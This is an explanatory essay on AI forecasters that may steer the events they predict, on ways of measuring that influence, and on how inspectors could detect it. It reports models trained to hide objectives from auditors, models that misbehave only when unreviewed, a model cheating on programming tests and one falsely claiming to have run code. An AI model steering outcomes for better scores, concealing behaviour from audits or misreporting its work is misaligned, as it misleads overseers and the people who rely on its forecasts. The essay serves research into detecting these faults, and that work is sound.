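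The result would then depend on the details of the reward. Afifi and colleagues use GRPO, a method that draws several forecasts for the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a live system at the original bank drew some forecasts of 0.05 and some of 0.99, and published one at random. All of them would be graded against the same outcome, so the model would gain nothing from making the question easier. But publishing a figure would make it accurate, so training would reinforce every forecast that agreed with it. The figure the model gave more often would be published more often and would tend to displace the other. GRPO would thus remove the preference for 0.99 but leave a drift like Kosoy's.

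Scoring an agent several times on the same event would bring back an incentive to accept a lower score now for higher scores later. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent to forecast one event on several dates, with a score for each date. If the forecasts were live and public, the agent could accept a poor score on an early date to make the event more predictable later, as in the first of Krueger and colleagues' tests.

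Developers can also grade a forecast against a later forecast. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun proposes this for models that pursue only rewards they will receive soon. In the essay's example, developers want an August forecast of a November election.

1. In August, they ask the model what it will predict in September about its own October forecast.
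2. In September, they ask what it will predict in October, and use the answer to grade the August forecast.
3. In October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to grade the September forecast.
4. In November, the election result determines the grade for the October forecast.

In theory, the model should try to make each forecast accurate, since the next one will be rewarded for correcting any mistake. Arun stresses that the chain of forecasts has to end in a real outcome, because otherwise the model could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. The essay also warns about forecasts that affect the result. In one scenario, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts a race, every company speeds up in response, and the prediction comes true.

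The 2025 proposal for larger training runs would apply a similar method to questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education, so no clear outcome would anchor the chain. The proposal also suggests training on later market prices, which a forecast may be able to move without affecting the event. Suppose a model publishes 70% when the market price is 50%, and traders who trust it push the price to 65%. Measured against the market price, the forecast's squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.0025, although the event is no more likely than before.

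| What the forecaster learns from | Can a forecast affect its own grade? | Does training reward steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved historical questions | No | No |
| Live questions, with forecasts kept private | No | No |
| Live questions with published forecasts, using a stopped gradient | Yes | No, but the forecasts can drift |
| Live questions with published forecasts, using reinforcement learning or selection by score | Yes | Yes, though the details of the reward can weaken the incentive |
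| Later forecasts or market prices | Yes, if later forecasters or traders see it | It can, even if the event itself does not change |

Hiding some answers at random, and training only on those, would move a live system from the fourth row to the second.

### An experiment that could settle the question

No one appears to have published a test of whether forecasters like these learn to steer events. Researchers could run one with simulated depositors whose reactions they set. They would train copies of the same model in each way listed in the table, then ask each copy about new banks and tell it truthfully whether depositors would read its forecast.

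The test needs banks where an honest forecast and a steering forecast differ. The second bank is suitable, and so is its mirror image.

| Real chance of failure after publishing P | Correct public forecast | Forecast with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 0.5P | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 + 0.5P | 0.4 | 0 |

A model that drifted to a fixed point, or worked one out, would answer 0.6 and 0.4. A model that steered would give answers closer to 1 and 0. An overconfident model would do the same, so the researchers would also need to test the model on banks that fail 60% or 40% of the time regardless of any published forecast. If the model exaggerated only when depositors would read and react to its forecast, that would be good evidence of steering.

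The copy trained only on resolved questions would give the most informative result. Most of the forecasters described here were trained this way, and Oesterheld and colleagues disagree with Hudson about this case. If that copy steered events, keeping forecasts out of the training loop would not be enough protection. If it answered 0.6 and 0.4, developers would have some reassurance about that model, but they would need to repeat the test on stronger ones. A very capable model might also recognise the simulation and answer honestly only in it. Researchers could rule this out only by examining the model's internal workings.

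## How strongly predictions change outcomes, and how this is measured

A predictor can steer events only if people react to its forecasts. How strongly they react also affects how much an operator should disclose. The bank example assumes a very strong reaction. Researchers have measured real reactions in a few settings and found effects ranging from large to undetectable.

### Performative power

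Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, gave the standard measure of an operator's influence. They define performative power as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], summed over every u in U.

U is the group of people or organisations that the operator can affect, and F is the set of actions it could take, such as deploying a different predictor. For each member u, z(u) is the outcome under current conditions, z_f(u) is the outcome if the operator took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The formula averages this distance over the group for each action, then takes the largest average ("sup").

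Suppose there are a hundred banks like the original one, and each outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. With no published forecast, about 60 would fail. The regulator could publish a forecast of either 0.05 or 0.99 for all of them. Publishing 0.05 would cut failures to 5, changing the outcome for at least 55 banks. Publishing 0.99 would raise failures to 99, changing the outcome for at least 39. The larger change is at least 55 out of 100, so the regulator's performative power is at least 0.55.

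The formula's result could be higher than the change in the failure rate, because changes in opposite directions cancel out only in the failure rate. If a forecast saved ten banks and ruined ten others, the failure rate would stay the same, but the outcome would change for twenty banks. A predictor can therefore have power even if a study finds no average effect.

The definition measures what an operator could do, regardless of what it has done so far. A regulator that always published 0.05 would have a power of at least 0.94, because it could switch to 0.99. An investigator can get a lower bound on power by measuring the effect of any one action, without trying every possible action or knowing how the predictor works or what its operator wants. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is not the same as harm. Inferring harm from power requires a separate argument about which outcomes are bad.

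"Performative Power" proves that an operator's power to change people's behaviour limits how much accuracy it can gain by steering them, so a predictor with very little power has little to gain from steering, whatever it learned in training. In the paper's model, where people change their own characteristics to get a better prediction from a firm, personalised predictions increase the firm's power, while competition can reduce it to zero, even with two firms.

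The result on competition probably does not apply to public forecasts. The firms in the model offer perfect substitutes, so customers can leave a firm that demands too much of them. But depositors who read two gloomy forecasts about their bank cannot escape the forecasts' effect by choosing between them.

### Why records are not enough

An operator usually can't find the influence of its forecasts in its records of past forecasts and outcomes, even with years of data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains why. A predictor normally gives the same forecast whenever it has the same information, so the records contain no identical banks with different forecasts to compare.

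In an invented example, each bank has a weakness, w, between 0 and 1. The predictor publishes a failure chance, P, equal to 0.8w, and banks fail at exactly that rate. The forecasts may have no influence, in which case the failure rate is 0.8w whatever the predictor publishes. Or the rate may be 0.4w + 0.5P, in which case half of the risk comes from the forecast. Both formulas fit the records perfectly because P has always been 0.8w. They would give different failure rates only if the predictor changed its forecasts.

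| Weakness | Forecast on record | Failure rate on record | Rate if the operator halves its forecasts and they have no influence | Rate if it halves them and they have influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if forecasts follow a fixed rule and have any effect on outcomes, the effect cannot be worked out from the records without further assumptions, even with more records of the same kind. They describe three situations in which it can be worked out, if the operator has kept every forecast it issued. They call the method "predicting from predictions" because it uses past forecasts as one of the inputs for predicting outcomes.

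The most reliable measurements use some randomness. The operator can withhold forecasts at random, or add a random amount of known size to each one, and then compare similar banks that received different forecasts. Some systems already add such noise to protect privacy. With small amounts of noise, the operator can measure only the effects of small changes, so shifting forecasts by a few points would not show what happens when a bank's forecast goes from 0.05 to 0.99. Randomness can also be unacceptable. A lender, for example, would have to charge some customers random interest rates, which current regulation prevents.

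Cut-offs provide the next best way to measure a prediction's effect. Suppose the regulator publishes only a label, "high risk", for every bank that scores above 0.5. Banks that score 0.49 and 0.51 are almost identical, but only those at 0.51 get the label, so the label probably caused any jump in the failure rate at the cut-off. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect on borderline banks. Extending the result to very weak or very strong banks requires assuming that the label adds the same risk to every bank.

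The last method relies on the forecasts depending on a bank's weakness in a more complicated way than the risk of failure does. If that risk would otherwise rise in a straight line with weakness but the forecasts follow a curve, any trace of the curve in the failure rates must come from the forecasts. This method is the least convincing because its assumption about how banks fail cannot be confirmed from the records.

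Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census income data, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. When one of the conditions held, including past predictions as an input gave good forecasts of what would happen under a new predictor. When none held, including them made the forecasts worse. Because the researchers simulated the effects, the tests confirm that the methods work when their assumptions are true, but not that the assumptions are true of real lenders or schools.

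Even in a randomised study, cases may influence each other. If a run at a bank with a published forecast spreads to a bank without one, the outcomes of the two groups will be more alike, and the study will understate the forecasts' influence. Randomising whole regions instead of single banks reduces this problem but leaves fewer cases to compare.

The other problem is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

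n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

cases in each group, where p is the average rate. Detecting a rise in bank failures from 50% to 60% takes about 400 banks in each group. Detecting a rise in a school graduation rate from 90% to 91% takes about 14,000 pupils in each. A small study that finds nothing may simply have been too small.

### Search results

The clearest measurement of a strong effect comes from web search. A search engine predicts which results will be most useful and puts those first, and people tend to click on whatever is first. The European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for using this tendency to favour its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the dispute was about how much a result's position affects the number of clicks it gets.

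Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without help from any search company. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. For each search, the extension left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. Over five months from September 2023, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable.

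| Change to the Google results page | Effect on the result that lost its place |
|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | Its share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% |
| First result moves to third place | Its share falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second result moves to third place | It loses 39% of its clicks |
| First result moves to second place, and advertisements and shopping boxes appear | It loses 66% of its clicks |

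The experiment also separates how well the ranking predicted clicks from how much it influenced them, which click records alone could not do. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would have found support for almost any order of the top three. But Google's own first choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were there. The ranking therefore reflected real differences in usefulness and also increased the differences in clicks.

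The researchers had personally contacted the 85 participants, who may therefore not be typical. However, the Commission had reported a similar loss of clicks in Britain for a drop of two places, which suggests the effect is not peculiar to this group. The figure for advertisements and shopping boxes is less certain because it comes from only the 3.2% of clicks made on pages where a shopping box would normally appear. The effect looked even larger on Bing, but only about 500 of the clicks were made there.

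Whether an effect counts as strong can depend on how it is reported. Hardt and colleagues reuse an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 4.8 clicks per thousand appearances, a 21% increase. An operator could make this effect look large by reporting only the percentage, or trivial by reporting only the number of extra clicks.

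### Schools and hospitals

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 pieces of information about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the risk of dropping out. State officials said its predictions could lead to help that kept pupils in school. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no instructions on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record how schools used them.

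In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly ten years of data. Its scores ranked pupils well by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no benefit. In the published version (2025), they argue that dropping out depends heavily on inequality between pupils' circumstances. Where this is so, they doubt that predictions about individuals add much, even if the predictions are accurate and effective help exists.

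*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites more favourable evidence from experiments in which early-warning systems reduced chronic absence and the number of pupils failing courses. The two findings are compatible because a school can notice and tackle absence within weeks, whereas graduation comes years after the warning and depends on many other things.

A risk score affects a pupil only through what a teacher does about it. Because nobody recorded the help that Wisconsin's schools gave, a weak result could have any of three explanations, each calling for a different remedy: teachers ignored the scores, they acted on them but the help didn't work, or they would have helped the same pupils anyway.

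Hospitals face a similar problem with risk alerts. If a protocol ties treatment to a score, as in the radiotherapy example, the score's influence equals the effect of the treatment on the patients whose treatment it changes. If the score is only advice, its influence also depends on how often doctors follow it. Suppose an alert leads doctors to treat an extra 10% of patients, and the treatment saves five in 100 who receive it. The alert then saves one patient in 200. If this lowered deaths from 10% to 9.5%, a trial would need about 56,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

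A trial would need only about 400 patients in each group to detect a rise in the share treated from 40% to 50%. Investigators can learn more from a trial of moderate size if they measure how doctors respond as well as how many patients die. They should also assign alerts by ward or hospital where possible, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to spot the same warning signs in others.

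### Election forecasts

Election forecasts show how a prediction can change what people believe without clearly changing what they do. In the United States, news coverage has shifted from reporting polls to reporting each candidate's chance of winning. Vote share and chance of winning are easy to confuse. If polls put a candidate at 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a typical error of two points, her chance of winning is about 84%.

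In experiments, including one with a representative national sample, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021, *Projecting Confidence*) found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning make people more certain of the result, confuse many of them and reduce turnout. One of the researchers reports in a post, also titled *projecting confidence*, that people were much more certain who would win a hypothetical race after seeing a chance of winning than after seeing the equivalent vote share with its margin of error. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻¹¹).

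The evidence on turnout is weaker. According to the Pew Research Center, very high or very low forecasts made participants in a behavioural economic game less likely to vote, though people have other reasons to vote in a real election, such as a sense of duty or pressure from friends. Westwood and colleagues also used a 2016 national election survey. An earlier version of their paper (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2019) reports that people who expected a decisive result were less likely to say they had voted. But people who care little about politics may be both more likely to expect an easy win and less likely to vote, and a survey cannot fully separate this from any effect of the expectation itself.

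An experiment in real elections found no clear effect on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) asked voters during the 2010 elections for state governors how close they thought the race would be, then showed some a poll suggesting a close race and others a poll suggesting a comfortable lead. The polls changed people's expectations, but those who saw a close race were not significantly more likely to vote. This result does not directly contradict the game, because polls seem to affect people's certainty less than a stated chance of winning does.

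Even if a forecast lowers turnout, it may not change who wins. If it kept 1% of the leading candidate's supporters at home and none of her opponent's, her share of the vote would fall from 52% to about 51.7%. A drop that small would change the winner only in a very close race, and a good forecast of such a race gives each candidate a nearly 50% chance of winning, so nobody has a reason to stay at home. The risk of changing the winner is greatest when forecasters are overconfident about a close race. Westwood and colleagues ask whether this helped Donald Trump in 2016, since Democrats and independents had been unusually confident of a decisive result, but their evidence is not enough to answer the question.

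### Warnings that cancel themselves

In financial markets, a trusted forecaster's influence can change direction over time. Suppose a famous investor warns of poor returns from private equity (funds that buy companies not traded on a stock exchange) and takes her own money out. Others follow her, and shares in the firms that run these funds fall, so at first the warning looks self-fulfilling.

Because people believed the investor's warning of poor returns, the funds now have less money to invest. If their managers can tell good companies from bad ones, they will give up the worst investments first, which raises the average return. For example, ten possible investments with returns of 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 20% have an average return of 11%. With half the money, the managers keep only the best five, which have an average return of 16%.

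A warning could look self-fulfilling after a month but self-defeating after five years. Anyone measuring a forecast's influence therefore has to choose the outcome and the date in advance. Otherwise, an operator could pick the date that makes the forecast's influence look smallest.

Self-defeating warnings also damage the reputation of the people who give them, a problem known as the prophet's paradox. If a teacher tells a pupil that he will fail an exam, and he then studies hard and passes, the teacher looks like a poor judge. If this happens often, people may stop believing her, or she may stop giving warnings that would have helped. She can protect herself with a conditional forecast, such as "you will fail unless you study for three hours a day". She could also keep some written predictions secret until after the exam, which would make them a fair test of her foresight. If she chose at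 random which pupils to warn, comparing their results with those of the other pupils would show her influence.

The private equity example is plausible but hard to test. Returns on private equity seem to have fallen in recent years, but the industry has also grown, which may have forced funds to accept worse investments and hire less skilled managers. The returns of young companies are also difficult to adjust for risk. If investors came to expect the pattern, they would buy as soon as a warning pushed prices down, which would remove most of the effect.

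### Prices and AI forecasts

Algorithms can move prices too. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang cite evidence that house price estimates on the property website Zillow affect sale prices. The post on election forecasts mentions an unconfirmed suggestion from 2012 that forecasts on the website FiveThirtyEight might be driving prediction markets.

There is even less public evidence about the AI forecasters now on sale. Mantic's co-founder suspects a small effect on markets but offers no measurement. No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether such forecasts change the events they predict.

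A company could at least measure, at little cost, how much its AI system's forecasts move prices on a prediction market. It would forecast 800 questions on the market, publish a random half of the forecasts, and record how far each price moved towards the forecast over the next day. If daily price changes typically vary by about five percentage points, 400 questions in each group would be enough to detect an average difference of one point between the groups.

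The unpublished half of the forecasts is essential, because prices should move towards a good forecast even if nobody sees it, as the market learns what the forecaster already knew. Suppose that prices moved two points towards the published forecasts and half a point towards the unpublished ones. Foresight would then account for half a point of the two-point movement, and influence for the other one and a half. A company that looked only at its published forecasts could credit the whole two points to foresight, or the whole two points to influence.

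Such a test would not show whether the forecasts change the events themselves. Finding that out for a treaty would require measuring what negotiators, donors or voters do in response to the forecasts.

### Where influence is strong

| Setting | What researchers measured | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Order of search results | Clicks | Strong |
| Win probabilities in elections | Voters' certainty about the result | Strong |
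| Election forecasts and polls | Turnout | Present in a game, not clearly present in real elections |
| School dropout scores | Graduation | Small or none |
| School early-warning systems | Absence and failed courses | Some improvement in experiments |
| Warnings by trusted investors | Little that separates influence from other causes | Unknown |
| AI forecasts of public events | Apparently nothing yet | Unknown |

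Influence is strongest where reacting is quick and easy, as with clicking on the first link or feeling more certain about an election. It is weakest where a forecast has to work through other people over several years, as in Wisconsin. A bank run is closer to the quick and easy cases, because moving a deposit takes a few minutes and anyone who waits may lose money if others are already withdrawing. None of these studies measured a reaction as extreme as that of the invented bank's depositors, but they also didn't look at situations where each person's reaction gives everyone else a reason to react.

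How much an operator discloses should depend on the stakes as well as the strength of a prediction's influence. Fybish and Susnjak propose rating each use of a predictor on two scales, one for how strongly it influences events and one for how serious the consequences would be. A search engine can move half of a website's clicks, which matters a lot to a shop but very little to most people searching. A forecast that made a bank run only slightly more likely could do far more damage.

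AI companies have a reason to measure their influence soon. A randomised comparison requires some people who have not seen the forecast. While only a few hedge funds and government departments buy these forecasts, a company can withhold some of them and compare the outcomes. Once most traders can get a similar forecast from a rival for a few dollars, withholding one company's forecast will change very little, so the comparison will show almost no influence even if AI forecasts as a whole are moving the market.

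## Whether inspection can show what a predictor believes about its influence

A regulator could measure how much its forecasts move depositors by withholding forecasts from some banks at random. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the predictor had accounted for those movements in its forecasts. To find out, an inspector has to examine the predictor itself, through its internal numbers, the reasoning it writes out, or how its answers change with the circumstances.

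### Representing influence and using it

An inspector might find that the predictor represents its own output as a cause of the outcome. If it forecasts bank runs, for example, the network would link the information that depositors will read the forecast to information about what they will do next. Large language models probably have the information needed for this, since their training text contains plenty about bank runs and market panics.

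Finding a representation of a predictor's influence inside it would not show that the representation changes the forecast. The predictor could contain everything needed to work out its influence and still give the same figure it would have given if nobody read the forecast.

If the forecast changes, the inspector also has to determine whether the predictor used its influence to be correct or to get a better score.

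An inspector who finds no representation of a predictor's influence in its network can at most rule out planned steering. Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can produce steering even in an agent too simple to represent its influence.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why it may be necessary to look inside a predictor. A capable predictor has to manage its own memory and computing time, and they worry that one might come to treat the rest of the world as another such resource and rearrange it to make prediction easier. They think it would be very hard to tell this predictor from a safe one by its behaviour, unless the tester could fool it about its own situation.

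### Microscope AI

The most ambitious kind of internal inspection would do without forecasts. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, calls it microscope AI. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a 2019 essay based on long exchanges with him, describes how developers would train a predictive model on a large body of data, then examine it with interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal numbers into concepts people understand. People would act on what they learned from the network and never ask it for an answer. Olah compares an oracle to Google Translate, which returns a translated sentence. A microscope would instead give people access to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate contains.

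A bank regulator with such a microscope could learn how loans, deposits and rumours contribute to failures, and perhaps learn the response function too. The network would publish nothing, so the regulator's staff, rather than the network, would choose between 0.05 and 0.99. Depositors would still react to whatever the staff announced.

Nobody can yet inspect a large model and read what it believes about its influence. Olah thought it possible in principle to turn a network into code that people could follow, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected models to become easier to read as they approached human ability, because stronger models form clearer concepts, and then harder again as their concepts became alien. He also accepted that microscopes, models that people study to learn what they know, were unlikely to compete with AI agents. They would struggle to compete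 with AI forecasters too, because most customers want a probability in ten minutes and have no use for a description of the network that produced it.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond to explain why a predictor's output can leave out what matters most. An AI system guards the diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each plan the system considers, a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the forecast video and approve the plan if the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end.

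Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so the video still shows a diamond. People would approve this plan, but the predictor must have represented the theft in some form to forecast what the camera would show afterwards. Eliciting latent knowledge would mean getting the predictor to report the theft.

A bank's record looks the same whether the bank was going to fail anyway or the forecast started the run. A predictor that had planned the run would have represented the difference between these two cases.

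One remedy is to add a second output, called a reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions in plain language. Developers can train the reporter only on cases that people understand, such as clumsy thefts, and Christiano and colleagues explain why it might not answer honestly about the rest. One possible reporter translates what the predictor has represented, while another reports what a person watching the video would conclude. Both answer every training question correctly, and their answers differ only for thefts that people cannot detect.

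The training cases could come from banks where a randomised study had measured the forecasts' influence. A reporter trained on these cases might learn to give the answer such a study would give. It would then miss any influence the study could not detect, such as a run that spreads from one bank to the next.

The diamond story assumes a predictor that reasons with a tidy diagram of causes, in which a separate part represents the theft. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models are messier, but argue that a method should at least work in the tidy case. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say, in an online discussion of their own paper, that they do not expect real models to contain such a diagram. An inspector may therefore find no single part of the network that represents "the effect of this forecast".

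### Checking for myopia during training

Inspecting a predictor only after training may be too late, because a predictor that already pursued a hidden goal could try to mislead the inspector. In an unfinished research agenda from about 2020, Hubinger proposed checking throughout training instead. Developers would start with a model too simple to deceive anyone and gradually make it more capable. At each stage, an overseer with interpretability tools would grade the model's internal processes as well as its answers, and reject any version that was not demonstrably acceptable. Hubinger hoped that a model would have to become detectably unacceptable before it could become deceptive.

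His leading candidate for "acceptable" was demonstrable myopia, a simpler property for an overseer to verify than good intentions. But a myopic predictor could still start the run at the original bank, so the overseer would also need to verify that the predictor is consequence-blind or uses its influence honestly.

Grading a model on how its internals look also rewards any change that makes them look better. The essay on Olah's views warns that such training may only make a model appear transparent. Hubinger thought this risk was manageable if the check worked before the model became deceptive. His views have since changed, and the agenda remained a proposal.

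### What audits have found

Researchers have tested inspection on models in which they had planted problems. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) then gave the same task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the ability to search the training data mattered most, and an ordinary customer of a forecasting company has neither.

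*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when users mention particular laws. The researchers trained the models not to reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

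| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a tool that has the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a tool that forces the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a tool that adjusts the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

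Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped only with some targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents describing it and had used the weaker of two methods to train the model to conceal it. They did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger concealment training. This pattern fits Anthropic's more favourable result, because Marks and colleagues had pioneered the document method. Nobody knows which kind of target a forecaster with an undesirable habit would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training.

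Someone inspecting a forecaster would have an advantage over these investigators, who had to guess what they were looking for, because the inspector already has a hypothesis to check, which is that the forecast depends on who will read it. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. In one case, the internal evidence pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator didn't work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

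The inspector must also examine the model at the right moment. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to keep a secret, which researchers could often extract from the models' internal numbers even when the models never stated it. But when asked for the secret directly, a model could refuse without drawing on it, so there was often nothing to find. Inspecting a forecaster while asking whether it considers its influence may be uninformative for the same reason. The inspector should instead record the forecaster's internal numbers while it makes a forecast that could affect the outcome, such as whether a bank will fail when the bank's depositors will read the answer.

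### Testing whether the representation matters

To learn whether a representation affects the forecast, the inspector has to change the representation and see whether the forecast changes. *AuditBench* includes a technique that can do this. Researchers take pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, record the model's internal numbers for each prompt, and calculate the average difference. They then add this difference to the internal numbers while the model answers another question.

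For a forecaster, one prompt in each pair would say that the regulator will publish the answer, and the other that the regulator will lock it away. The inspector would take the difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of prompt and add it while the model answers a question about a locked-away forecast. If the forecast changed as though depositors were going to read it, that would be evidence that the model's representation of whether the answer will be published affects the answer.

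The evidence would need controls, because altering a network can produce misleading results. When researchers adjusted the *AuditBench* models towards honesty, the models often described faults they did not have, and the investigators wasted time looking for them. An inspector should therefore try the same alteration on questions where readers of the prediction can't affect the outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas.

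A newer method requires only permission to train a copy of the model, not access to its internal numbers. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first built five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The other never misbehaved. The researchers tried ten ways of provoking the bad behaviour, collecting 100 answers from each model each time, but could not tell the two models in each pair apart.

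They then trained every model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, letting only a small, randomly chosen share of its parameters change. With a share of 5%, the models that already had the hidden behaviour learned it faster in all five pairs. The share matters because neither model learns anything if too few parameters can change, and both learn easily if all of them can.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims that it has run code. When training could change only 5% of the numbers, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached after unrestricted training. For two behaviours it was not known to have, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

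A forecaster that exaggerates only when people will read its forecasts would resemble the planted models, which misbehaved only under certain instructions. An inspector could train one copy on exaggerated forecasts about banks whose depositors will read them, and another on equally exaggerated forecasts that nobody will read. If the first copy learned much faster, the forecaster probably already exaggerated when people would read its forecasts. This would not reveal why it did so. Kane and colleagues also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

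### What the written reasoning shows

Most AI forecasters write out their reasoning before giving a number, and the easiest way to inspect them is to read it. A line such as "publishing this figure may start a run, so the true risk is higher" is evidence that the forecaster took its own influence into account. But the written reasoning can differ from the calculation that produced the number. Scientist AI's explanation traces are meant to narrow this gap, but nobody has shown that they do so in a working system.

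Qwen's false claims about running code show how much a model's account of its work can differ from what it did. A forecaster with the same fault could write that it had simulated the depositors' reactions when it had not. An inspector can check that claim against the computer's logs, which record whether any program ran, but there is no such log for a claim like "I gave little weight to how depositors might react".

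The *AuditBench* models show that a model's failure to mention a behaviour is also poor evidence that it lacks that behaviour. The researchers rewrote answers that gave away the models' hidden behaviours, and training on the rewritten answers made the models much less likely to reveal those behaviours when asked. All of them still displayed the behaviours more strongly than the original model did. A company could accidentally produce a similar result if it rewarded its forecaster for reasoning that customers find reassuring, since this might train away any mention of bank runs without changing the forecasts.

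Hubinger and colleagues add a worry specific to predictors. A language model that writes out its reasoning may be predicting how some person would reason. Trusting the text then means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting.

An inspector can test a predictor's written reasoning by adding one fact to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it whenever the forecast changes. Suppose the inspector asks about 200 banks, then asks again, adding that depositors will read the forecast. If the forecast changed by more than its usual variation for 80 banks, but the reasoning mentioned depositors for only 20 of those, it would have disclosed the added fact's effect in a quarter of the cases where there was one. If the reasoning also mentioned depositors for another 50 banks whose forecasts did not change, it would be citing a fact that made no difference to those forecasts.

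### Checking forecasts against one another

An inspector can find some faults in a model's forecasts without knowing anything about the model or waiting for outcomes, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops work by Fluri and colleagues (2023) into ten checks based on these rules. In the simplest example, a forecaster gives Donald Trump a 0.5 chance of being elected president and gives someone other than Trump a 0.7 chance. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.2.

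A trader's guaranteed profit can measure the size of the mistake. Suppose the forecaster will buy, at prices equal to its stated probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if Trump wins and another that pays $1 if someone else does. A trader sells it both tickets for $1.20, pays out $1 whoever wins, and keeps 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues use a refined version of this measure, in which prices move as people trade, and count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least one cent. By their formula, this forecaster would lose about four cents.

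Among the models tested, all from 2024, the more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including checks on conditional probabilities. But consistency is easy to fake. Adjusting forecasts to pass particular checks did not improve their performance on other checks or make them more accurate.

Most of these checks cannot detect influence. A predictor that publishes a 0.99 chance of failure, and would give a 0.01 chance of survival if asked, is consistent even while it causes the run. But one of the ten checks can be adapted to distinguish representing influence from using it. It requires the overall chance of an event to equal the average of its chances under two conditions, weighted by how likely each condition is.

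Suppose the regulator will toss a coin, announce a 0.99 chance of failure if it lands heads and announce nothing if it lands tails. The inspector asks the predictor three questions about the original bank:

1. How likely is failure if the coin lands heads? The predictor answers 0.99.
2. How likely is failure if it lands tails? The predictor answers 0.60.
3. How likely is failure overall? The answer should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.795.

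A predictor that answers 0.60 to the last question can work out the effect of an announcement but has left it out of its forecast. The coin matters because the predictor can't learn anything about the bank from it, whereas it could from a regulator's own decision to announce 0.99.

### The same question, sealed and published

The coin test is about a figure that someone else chose. To learn how a predictor treats its own forecast, an inspector can ask it the same question twice, saying once that the answer will stay sealed until the outcome is known and once that depositors will read it immediately.

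The second bank, where R(P) = 0.3 + 0.5P, and its mirror image, where R(P) = 0.2 + 0.5P, are again suitable test cases. Suppose each bank has a 0.5 chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast.

| Type of predictor | Sealed answer for either bank | Published answer for the second bank | Published answer for its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
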